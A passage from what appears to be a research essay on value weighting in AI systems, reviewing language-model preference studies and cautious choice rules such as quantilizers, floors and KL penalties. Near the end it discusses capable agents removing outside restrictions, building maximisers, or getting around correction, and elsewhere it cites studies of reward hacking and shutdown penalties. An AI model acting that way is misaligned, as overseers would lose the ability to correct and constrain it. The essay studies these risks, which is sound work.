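Even if we accept the theorem, it doesn't imply that small shifts in weights make choices jump. Its value scores are utilities, which may rise more slowly with each extra hour spent, and with such diminishing returns the choice changes gradually. The theorem also doesn't show that training produces coherent agents. The usual reason to expect coherence is that incoherent agents can be exploited. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each exchange and end up with the item it started with. But this creates pressure toward coherence only if someone exploits the agent during training or use.

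A second result, which doesn't involve gambles, is that if the feasible set is convex (it contains every mixture of its points), every efficient option maximises some weighted sum with no negative weights. The points that beat an efficient option on every value lie outside the feasible set, so a straight line through the option, or a flat surface if there are more than two values, can separate those points from the set. The slope of the line gives the weights. In any single choice from such a set, an agent that picks an efficient option therefore acts as if it were maximising a weighted sum.

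The weights that fit an agent's choices may differ from one choice to the next, though. Suppose an agent always equalises its scores on A and B. On the straight frontier it picks 50 and 50, which fits only equal weights. If each hour on A starts to yield two units, it picks about 67 and 67, which fits only a weight of one third on A and two thirds on B. The agent's rule is the same, but the inferred weights have changed because they depend on the slope of the frontier.

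### Reward and what a system learns from it

Developers train systems on weighted sums of rewards, which is the most practical argument for premise 1. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, disputes the step from the reward to the system's goal. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it would reliably choose getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. An agent rewarded for eating pizza would qualify only if it would skip the pizza to get the reward. Turner argues that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce such agents, because he thinks reward strengthens whatever computations led to it and training leaves the agent with those computations rather than a wish for more reward. He later specified that he meant model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. Developers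 commonly use such methods on language models.

Reward weights can matter even if the model doesn't care about reward. If training goes on long enough, behaviour on familiar prompts approaches whatever scores highest, so changing the weights from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51 can still produce a different model. Turner's argument does apply once training ends. Changing the weights in a finished model's training script has no effect until training resumes, whereas a system that pursued the reward might change its plans as soon as it learned of the change. On unfamiliar tasks, a model that has learned to be thorough may also stay thorough where the reward would have favoured brevity.

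How long changes in reward weights can affect a system's behaviour depends on the system. The essay *two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* points out that learning and acting are separate only in agents with a training cut-off. An agent that keeps learning in use does both at once, so a change in its reward weights can keep affecting its behaviour.

### Values that depend on the context

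A system's values may also affect its choices only in certain situations and never be added into a common total. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) offered language models a premium option, with cues that suggested either pleasure or practical use. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium option with a pleasure cue. Describing the purchase as a special treat instead of a normal one raised the rate by 248 percent, and paying with a gift card instead of a checking account raised it by 36 percent.

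A weighted sum can accommodate this if its weights vary with the context, as they do in Xu's effective reward. But if the weights may change freely, the sum fits almost any behaviour, so it predicts very little. Letting the weights vary also weakens the amplification argument. Suppose a system faces 1,000 kinds of situation, each with the straight frontier, and A's weight is spread evenly between 0.30 and 0.70 across them. If the weight falls by 0.02 everywhere, the choice changes only in the 50 or so situations where the weight was just above one half. If the weight were 0.51 in every situation, the same fall would change all 1,000 choices.

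A model may apply different priorities to the same question on different occasions. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, repeatedly asked seven open-weight models to compare pairs of items, including people whom a runaway car might hit. GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive and the executive before an old woman, but the old woman before the athlete. Across nearly all models and tasks, such inconsistencies were larger than a single ranking with random errors could explain.

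Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model acts as if it drew one of several consistent rankings each time. On the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from one for Gemma 4 31B to almost five for DeepSeek-R1 14B. But OLMo 3 7B also had almost five when comparing the populations of US cities, a task that doesn't involve values, so some of these rankings may reflect patchy knowledge.

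If a system chooses which value to follow at random, in proportion to the value weights, it does not amplify a shift in those weights. It picks all-A 51 percent of the time before the weights swap and 49 percent afterwards.

### Rules, strict priorities and values that can be satisfied

Some commitments may be limits rather than weights. Suppose an agent rejects every plan with an accident risk above 1 percent, then picks the remaining plan with the highest total score. No reweighting can make the agent accept a plan that breaks this rule, but a small change in the limit, or in a risk estimate close to it, can change the agent's choice. For example, the agent would choose a fast plan that scores 100 points at a risk of 0.9 percent over a slow plan that scores 60 at 0.2 percent. If new data raise the fast plan's estimated risk to 1.1 percent, or if the limit is lowered to 0.8 percent, the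 agent switches to the slow plan and gives up 40 points.

A strict priority behaves similarly. Suppose an agent maximises its score on A and uses B only to break ties. It prefers a plan that scores 50 on A and 0 on B to one that scores 49.9 on A and 100 on B. If the second plan's score on A rises to 50.1, the agent switches to it, and its score on B goes from 0 to 100.

Defenders of premise 1 can reply that a weighted sum can imitate a strict priority. In the original comparison, any weight on A more than 1,000 times B's gives the same choice, so cutting a ratio of 2,000 by a few percent doesn't change it. Some ratio is large enough for any finite list of options, but none is if the options vary continuously, because differences on A can then be arbitrarily small. A strict priority also violates one of the axioms behind Harsanyi's theorem, because the agent would refuse even the slightest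 risk to A for any gain on B.

It is hard to tell from behaviour alone which of these a model has. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) had language models play a game in which choosing 3 earned the most points but, in most versions, also brought a penalty such as shutdown or reduced computing power. They varied the penalty's severity from 0 to 10 and sampled 50 answers at each level. They found no detectable trade-off in 26 of the 48 combinations of model and consequence, and a switching point within the range in 15. They conclude that current models lack unified preferences. But a model that takes the points at every severity could be following a strict priority, ignoring the threat, or maximising a weighted sum whose switching point lies beyond the scale.

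Finally, some values can be fully satisfied. Suppose hours on project B beyond the first 30 add nothing. With weights of 0.51 on A and 0.49 on B, the agent still gives A all 100 hours. If the weights are swapped, it gives B 30 hours and A the other 70, and raising B's weight further changes nothing. An agent with 1,000 hours would also move only 30, so greater capability doesn't make this jump larger. If A needs only 70 hours, an agent with 100 hours satisfies both values at any positive weights. Premise 1 still holds in these cases, because the agent maximises a weighted sum of capped scores, but the weights matter much less.

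### What measurements of finished models show

The best-known evidence that language models have something like a utility function comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). They had 23 models choose between pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and fitted a utility to each outcome, allowing for some random variation. The fit improved with scale, and in the largest models fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle, which shows a consistent ranking. In a separate test with free-form questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their own highest-ranked option over 60 percent of the time. This is closer to maximisation, although the models only had to name an option, without doing anything to bring it about.

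Neither test shows that a model maximises a weighted sum, because the utilities are for whole outcomes, not separate values. When Mazeika and colleagues varied the quantity of a good, its utility grew roughly with the logarithm of the quantity. If a model divided a resource by maximising a weighted sum of such utilities, a small change in the weights would shift the split only slightly rather than make it jump, as with the logarithmic projects earlier.

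Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, tested 20 models that had to start on the task they chose. On questions in the style of the website Quora, more capable models had fewer cycles (a correlation of −0.67) and stronger preferences (0.51). Some models tend to favour whichever option comes first, or whichever comes second. Without the six most biased models, the correlation with cycles on these questions was −0.60. On a set of professional tasks, after a similar exclusion, it was only −0.25, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered figures, since a preference that depends on position is also incoherent. Although the models had to act on their choices, those choices establish only a ranking of tasks.

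Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for maximisation more directly. They fitted a ranking of outcomes for each of seven models, and these rankings predicted 94 percent of held-out choices. Then they had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. Judges who didn't know the outcome favoured the entry written for the model's preferred outcome 51 percent of the time, no better than chance. Entries written after a direct appeal to do well won 77 percent of their comparisons. So these models ranked outcomes consistently but didn't work harder for the ones they ranked highly. Their work did get worse when winning would fund something harmful, so they weren't indifferent to consequences in general. Zhou and Ackerman didn't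 test the latest frontier models.

Even the ranking may be less consistent than it looks. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took statements from Mazeika and colleagues and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They then had models compare each version with 30 other statements. A more desirable version should never win less often against the same statement than a less desirable one, and any weighted sum with a positive weight on the varied feature would meet this condition. On average, the condition held for only 59.5 percent of the comparisons, although the models almost always ordered the seven versions correctly when they compared them directly. The table gives the share without any reversal for three sizes of GPT-5.4.

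| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 percent | 58.2 percent |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 percent | 74.3 percent |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 percent | 58.6 percent |

Reasoning improved consistency at every size, but the largest model was less consistent than the middle one. The measure is strict, since one small dip disqualifies all seven versions. By a looser measure, most cases showed a clear upward trend. The results suggest that the models respond to how desirable an outcome is, but not through one stable score.

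Other studies rank values instead of outcomes. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) rated 16 values by how often models chose the actions that expressed them in dilemmas. For GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this ranking correlated slightly negatively with the one each model stated when asked. These ratings are not value weights, because they also depend on how much is at stake for each value in the dilemmas. If the dilemmas pit serious breaches of privacy against trivial delays, a model will often choose privacy even if it weights privacy and speed equally.

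An overall ranking can also hide differences between contexts, so *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) computes win rates separately for each online community its dilemmas come from. Forcing a model to choose may create a preference where it has none. *Mind the Gap* (2026) therefore lets models answer "Equal" or "Depends" and leaves those answers out of the ranking.

Rewording is a problem for all of these methods. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested how 30 models chose between short-term and long-term options. Some models' choices shifted by more than 20 percentage points between framings of the same options, while others' barely changed. A measured change in a model's priorities could therefore come from the wording of the questions.

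### What a value weight can still mean

For a system that isn't an explicit maximiser, a value weight can summarise how strongly a value's score affects the probability that the system chooses an option, over a stated range of situations. Such a weight is useful if it predicts new choices.

There is some evidence that weights of this kind exist. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) had language models play three games about shared resources and used their moves to estimate how much they cared about their own payoff, others' payoffs, inequality and the environment, while allowing for short-sighted planning and random errors. The estimates from one game helped to predict choices in the others, but estimates from standard preference questionnaires didn't do so consistently. Because the method assumes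 a utility function, its success shows that such a function is a useful description, but doesn't show that a model computes one. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) notes the same limitation in its own method, and finds that models fall short of maximising expected utility.

The Boltzmann rule fits this reading well. According to Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, a model that must answer with a single token follows a rule of this form exactly, with its raw output for each answer as the score. This holds for any such model because of how it turns outputs into probabilities, so it doesn't show that the scores are coherent. They found that the scores were coherent about economic content, such as risk and return, but that features of the question that should have been irrelevant also affected them.

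On this reading, the claim that stronger systems respond more *sharply* partly holds, because under the Boltzmann rule a more decisive model is more sensitive to its weights near a switching point. Mazeika and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both found that more capable models are more decisive, but neither group changed a weight and measured the response near a switching point.

The claim that the change is *larger* in a more capable system has less support. It holds only if the same weights guide many decisions in the same direction, which isn't clear for models whose priorities depend on wording or context.

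Premise 1 can still hold for a larger system that contains a language model. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, describe software that prompts a model to estimate how much a person would pay for various items, fits a utility function to the answers and picks actions by their estimated utility. They found that no single utility function fits the answers faithfully. If the fitted function is a weighted sum, the software maximises it even though its weights are likely to be somewhat wrong.

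## Choice rules that limit or smooth the jump

Software that scores options with a fitted utility function doesn't have to pick the highest-scoring option. Its designers can keep the values and weights and change only the rule that turns scores into a choice. In the 100-hour example, some rules cut the 100-hour jump to 2 hours or less, while others barely reduce it. All of them lose some of the weighted sum when the weights are nearly equal.

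### Multiplying the scores, or setting floors

A *weighted product* raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. On the straight frontier, this gives A 51 hours before the weights swap and 49 afterwards, as logarithmic returns did. With weights of 0.51 and 0.49, the plan's weighted sum is 50.02, about 1 point below the 51 for all-A. The gap is larger when one value clearly matters more. With weights of 0.80 and 0.20, A gets 80 hours and the weighted sum is 68, compared with 80 for all-A.

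When a rule multiplies the scores on each value, the choice doesn't depend on the units. Counting B in half-units multiplies every option's product by the same factor, so the weights need no adjustment. But a score of zero on any value, however minor, makes the whole product zero. Like diminishing returns, the rule makes the choice change gradually only if there are intermediate options.

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) is the closest test on language models. It transforms two rewards before adding them, so that the sum acts like a logical "and" and a response does well only if it is good in both respects. This method beat adding the untransformed rewards, even where the model stayed too close to its starting point to exploit errors in the rewards much. That supports using it to get balanced responses, but the paper compared ways of combining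 rewards and did not compare different weights.

A *floor* is a minimum that the agent must give each value before it maximises anything. With floors of 40 hours for each project, A gets 60 hours before the swap and 40 afterwards. The jump shrinks from 100 hours to 20, and the agent's score falls by 0.8 points. With weights of 0.80 and 0.20, the same floors lower the score by 24 points.

Floors must grow with the agent's abilities. If the agent has 1,000 hours and the floors stay at 40 hours, the swap moves 920 hours, whereas floors of 40 percent would limit the move to 200 hours. If the agent has only 70 hours, it can't meet both 40-hour floors, and someone has to decide which project comes first.

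Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) explain in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* that floors appeal to developers because a model should never neglect safety, but also shouldn't be so cautious that it provides no information. They cite a 2025 method by Chehade and colleagues that lets users set such constraints while a model generates text.

### Choosing at random near the top

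Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the *quantilizer* in a 2016 workshop paper, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer ranks a reference set of options by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q. The reference set might contain the actions a person could take, weighted by how likely people are to take them.

Suppose the reference set contains every split from 0 to 100 hours on A, all equally likely. At q = 0.1, the agent picks a split with 90 to 100 hours on A before the weights swap and 0 to 10 afterwards, so A's average falls from 95 to 5. At q = 0.5, the average still falls, but only from 75 to 25. As with best-of-n, only the ranking of the splits matters, so changing A's weight from 0.5001 to 0.4999 moves just as many hours.

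Taylor designed the rule to limit a different danger, harm that the score omits. Suppose that any split with less than one hour on either project does 1,000 points of such harm. These splits make up 2 percent of the reference set, so a random draw from the set has an expected harm of 20 points. At q = 0.1, the quantilizer picks such a split 10 percent of the time, for an expected harm of 100 points. A maximiser always picks one, so its expected harm is 1,000 points.

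A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of a random choice from the reference set, because no option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the random choice. Taylor showed that quantilizing is the best strategy among those with this guarantee. Best-of-10 sampling has the same tenfold limit as a quantilizer with q = 0.1, since an option has only ten chances to be drawn. In this example, best-of-10 sampling gives A an average of 91 hours before the swap and 9 afterwards.

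The protection depends heavily on the reference set. If the set contained only splits with 40 to 60 hours on A, the averages at q = 0.1 would be 59 and 41. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad. If an agent quantilizes three decisions separately at q = 0.1, a particular sequence of actions can become up to 1,000 times as likely as before, so the limit on harm that depends on the whole sequence is a factor of 1,000 rather than 10. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to sequential decisions, assuming that harms are independent, and gives an algorithm that isn't qualitatively harder than ordinary optimization.

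*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) tested the idea in a grid world. One, two or four tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and one corrupt tile appeared to be worth 1 but was worth nothing. A standard learning agent earned a high apparent reward and a low true one. The quantilizing agent earned a similar apparent reward and a much higher true one, though its results varied more. Its true reward improved greatly when there was more than one good tile, as expected, because a random pick from four good tiles and the corrupt one is good four times in five. The error was in a value score, so the test is only weak evidence about reweighting.

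### When the right weights are uncertain

If a designer doesn't know the right weights, averaging over the possibilities doesn't remove the jump. Suppose A's right weight is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.41 to 0.61. An option's average total is then its total at the average weight, 0.51, so all 100 hours go to A. If the range moves down by 0.02, they all go to B. Grand-Clément shows that this holds for policies too: if several reward models share the same environment, averaging over them gives a single reward that is again a weighted sum.

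Averaging advisers' estimates can make the shifts themselves smaller. If one of ten advisers lowers an estimate of A's weight by 0.02, the average falls by only 0.002. That smaller shift is less likely to cross the switching point, but if it does, the optimizer still moves every hour away from A.

A more cautious designer can have the agent judge each option by its worst total over a range of weights. If A's weight can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, spending all the hours on A could be worth as little as 40, while an even split is worth 50 at every weight. The agent therefore spends 50 hours on each project, and a shift in A's weight from 0.51 to 0.49 doesn't change its choice because both values are within the range.

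This holds only while the range includes 0.5. Suppose the range always extends 0.1 on either side of the designer's estimate. When the estimate rises above 0.60, A is the better project at every weight in the range, and the agent moves its other 50 hours to A. The rule replaces one jump of 100 hours with two jumps of 50, at estimates of 0.40 and 0.60.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a related kind of pessimism to best-of-n sampling. It subtracts a penalty from each answer's estimated reward, in proportion to how uncertain the estimate is. The paper deals with uncertainty in the scores, but the same idea can be applied to the weights. If the only uncertainty is an error of up to 0.1 in A's weight, an option's total is uncertain by up to 0.1 times the difference between its two scores, and subtracting that amount gives the option's lowest possible total.

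If the weights could be anything from 0 to 1, an option's worst total is its lowest score. An agent that maximises this ignores the weights but becomes sensitive to the units. Counting B in half-units would make it give A about 67 hours instead of 50. The agent may also miss a better option. In Grand-Clément's example, it treats scores of (1, 1) and (1, 2) as equally good, although the second is clearly better. Choosing the highest sum among the tied options fixes this.

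A worst-case rule can also respond gradually to the weights. The *Tchebycheff* rule multiplies each value's shortfall from its best attainable score by that value's weight, then makes the largest result as small as possible. In the 100-hour example, spending *a* hours on A leaves a shortfall of 100 − *a* on A and *a* on B. The rule chooses the point where the weighted shortfalls are equal, which is 51 hours on A before the swap and 49 afterwards. It can also choose options inside a dent in the frontier. Qiu and colleagues recommend this rule for multi-objective reinforcement learning because each point on a straight frontier is the best choice at its own set of weights. Their algorithms need an agent that may randomise, and they leave efficient algorithms for deterministic policies as an open question.

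Son and colleagues apply worst-case weights to language models. Their method builds a response in blocks of text:

1. The reference model proposes several candidate blocks.
2. For each objective, a trained predictor estimates the final reward that each block would lead to.
3. The method finds the weights that make the best attainable result, after a KL penalty, as poor as possible.
4. It adds the block with the highest weighted sum at those weights, then repeats the process.

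The weights in step 3 tend to equalise the expected rewards, so the worst-performing objective gets more weight. The method outperformed its baselines on worst-case reward with up to ten objectives. No user supplies the weights, so they can't drift, but users also can't directly specify that one objective matters more.

### Penalising departures from a reference

The KL penalty that developers already use in training, if large enough, makes the response to a reweighting gradual. With the same reference set as the quantilizer and a selection strength of k = 1, A's average falls from 66 hours to 34 when the weights swap. At k = 0.1, it falls from 52 to 48. Unlike a quantilizer, an agent with this penalty considers how far ahead an option is, so at k = 1 a reweighting from 0.5001 to 0.4999 changes A's average by only about a third of an hour.

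The usual penalties are far too small to limit the jump. At the common value of β, the odds between the thorough and the brief answer are 485 million to 1. Keeping them below 2 to 1 would require a β of about 0.029, which is 29 times the common value.

Developers don't have to retrain a model to try out different penalties. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a version of best-of-n that draws the number of samples from a Poisson distribution. By adjusting the average number of samples, developers can get close to the best possible trade-offs between reward and KL divergence.

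Finding the right strength of selection is harder. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested softer selection among 75 candidates in models that control robots. Without selection, the robots completed 43.8 percent of tasks safely. The better settings added about 8 or 9 percentage points, but very soft selection lost most of this gain. No setting was best for every type of error, and the paper calls the method "a modest mitigation".

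*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows why a limit may work for one error and fail for another. In its exact calculation with five possible outputs, the average true reward is 0.31 without optimization. Optimizing a faulty proxy raises it to about 0.67, but stronger optimization lowers it to 0.40. A method restricted to a bounded family of distributions ends at 0.60 with the first proxy, but falls to about 0.04 with a second faulty proxy.

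### Is the caution worth its cost?

One objection to cautious rules is that they all lose value if the weights are right. The usual reply is that accepting this loss gives protection in case the weights are wrong. The table shows how many points each rule loses compared with the best plan. In the "wrong" column, the agent uses weights of 0.51 and 0.49 when the right ones are 0.49 and 0.51.

| Rule | Hours on A before and after the swap | Cost if the weights are right | Cost if they are wrong | Cost at 0.80 and 0.20, if right |
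|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 100, 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Weighted product or Tchebycheff | 51, 49 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 12 |
| Floors of 40 hours | 60, 40 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 24 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 95, 5 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 3 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 75, 25 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 15 |
| Worst case within 0.1 of the estimate | 50, 50 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| KL penalty, k = 1 | 66, 34 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1 |

In every row, the losses with right and wrong weights add up to 2 points, so whatever a cautious rule gives up when the weights are right, it saves when they are wrong. If the designer is 90 percent sure of the weights, the expected loss is 0.2 points for the plain weighted sum and about 1 point for the weighted product. A cautious rule does as well on average as the plain sum only if the reverse weights are just as likely to be right, and if they are more likely, the designer should use them. The objection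 is correct by the standard of the expected weighted sum, because no rule can beat maximising the sum at the average weights.

The reply is much stronger if the weighted sum is the wrong standard. If an outcome is only as good as the scarcer of the two values, as with food and water earlier, floors guarantee 40 points and the weighted product guarantees 49, while the plain weighted sum scores zero. The quantilizer with q = 0.1 averages 5. So the rules protect better against combining the values wrongly than against slightly wrong weights, and a product or floors protect better than a quantilizer. A designer who knows that people need both values should put that into the objective, and keep the rule for cases where nobody is sure.

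Developers may also want to avoid rare, very bad results, even if this lowers the average. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) predicted a range of rewards for each response instead of a single number, then used that range to train an 8-billion-parameter model with a reward that accounts for risk. The results suggest that this model gives fewer very poor responses than one trained on the expected reward.

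In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), agents instructed on when to quit a task scored 0.40 higher on safety on average, and most lost little helpfulness. That loss comes from declining risky tasks, and the loss from splitting resources between values could be very different. According to *When to use quantilization*, imitating the reference behaviour is often better than quantilizing. In one of the settings the paper analyses, quantilizing is best only if some fairly common actions do substantially better than imitation.

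### Would a capable system keep such a rule?

A more capable agent may have more to gain by dropping its rule. With 1,000 hours and weights of 0.80 and 0.20, floors of 40 percent lower the weighted total by 240 points instead of 24. Whether the agent would want those points depends on what it values. If it values the weighted product itself, it has good reason to keep the rule, because plain maximising would put every hour into A and reduce the product to zero.

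An agent that values the weighted sum and treats the floors as an outside restriction would gain by removing them. To prevent this, the floors would have to apply to all the consequences of its actions, including changes to itself and the behaviour of any system it builds.

A similar worry applies to agents that only aim for a good enough score, since building a maximiser is an effective way to get one. According to MIRI's summary, a quantilizer can avoid this if handing decisions to a maximiser is bizarre by the standards of the reference set. If the action has a probability of one in a million there, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes it at most once in 100,000 decisions on average. For a system that makes 100,000 decisions a day, that could still be once a day. Handing over a decision may also not be bizarre, because people often leave problems to optimization software.

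Cross and colleagues suggest that systems like quantilizers could be easier to correct when someone discovers a mistake in their values, whereas a maximiser might try to get around the correction. This is a better argument for limiting optimization than the points saved in the 100-hour example, but their theorems don't establish it, so it remains a conjecture.

Some cautious rules also give an agent reason to abandon its own plans. Suppose an agent judges options by their worst total with A's weight between 0.4 and 0.6. It can choose all-A, which scores 100 on A and 0 on B, all-B, which scores the reverse, or a compromise that scores 48 on each value. The agent prefers a coin toss between all-A and all-B to the compromise, because the toss averages 50 on each value. But if the coin lands on all-A, that plan's worst total is only 40, and the agent would rather switch to the compromise. Someone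 could charge it for the toss and then again for the switch. An agent that multiplies the average scores has the same problem. An agent that works out the product for each possible result and then averages the products avoids it, because both results of the toss have a product of zero and it chooses the compromise from the start.
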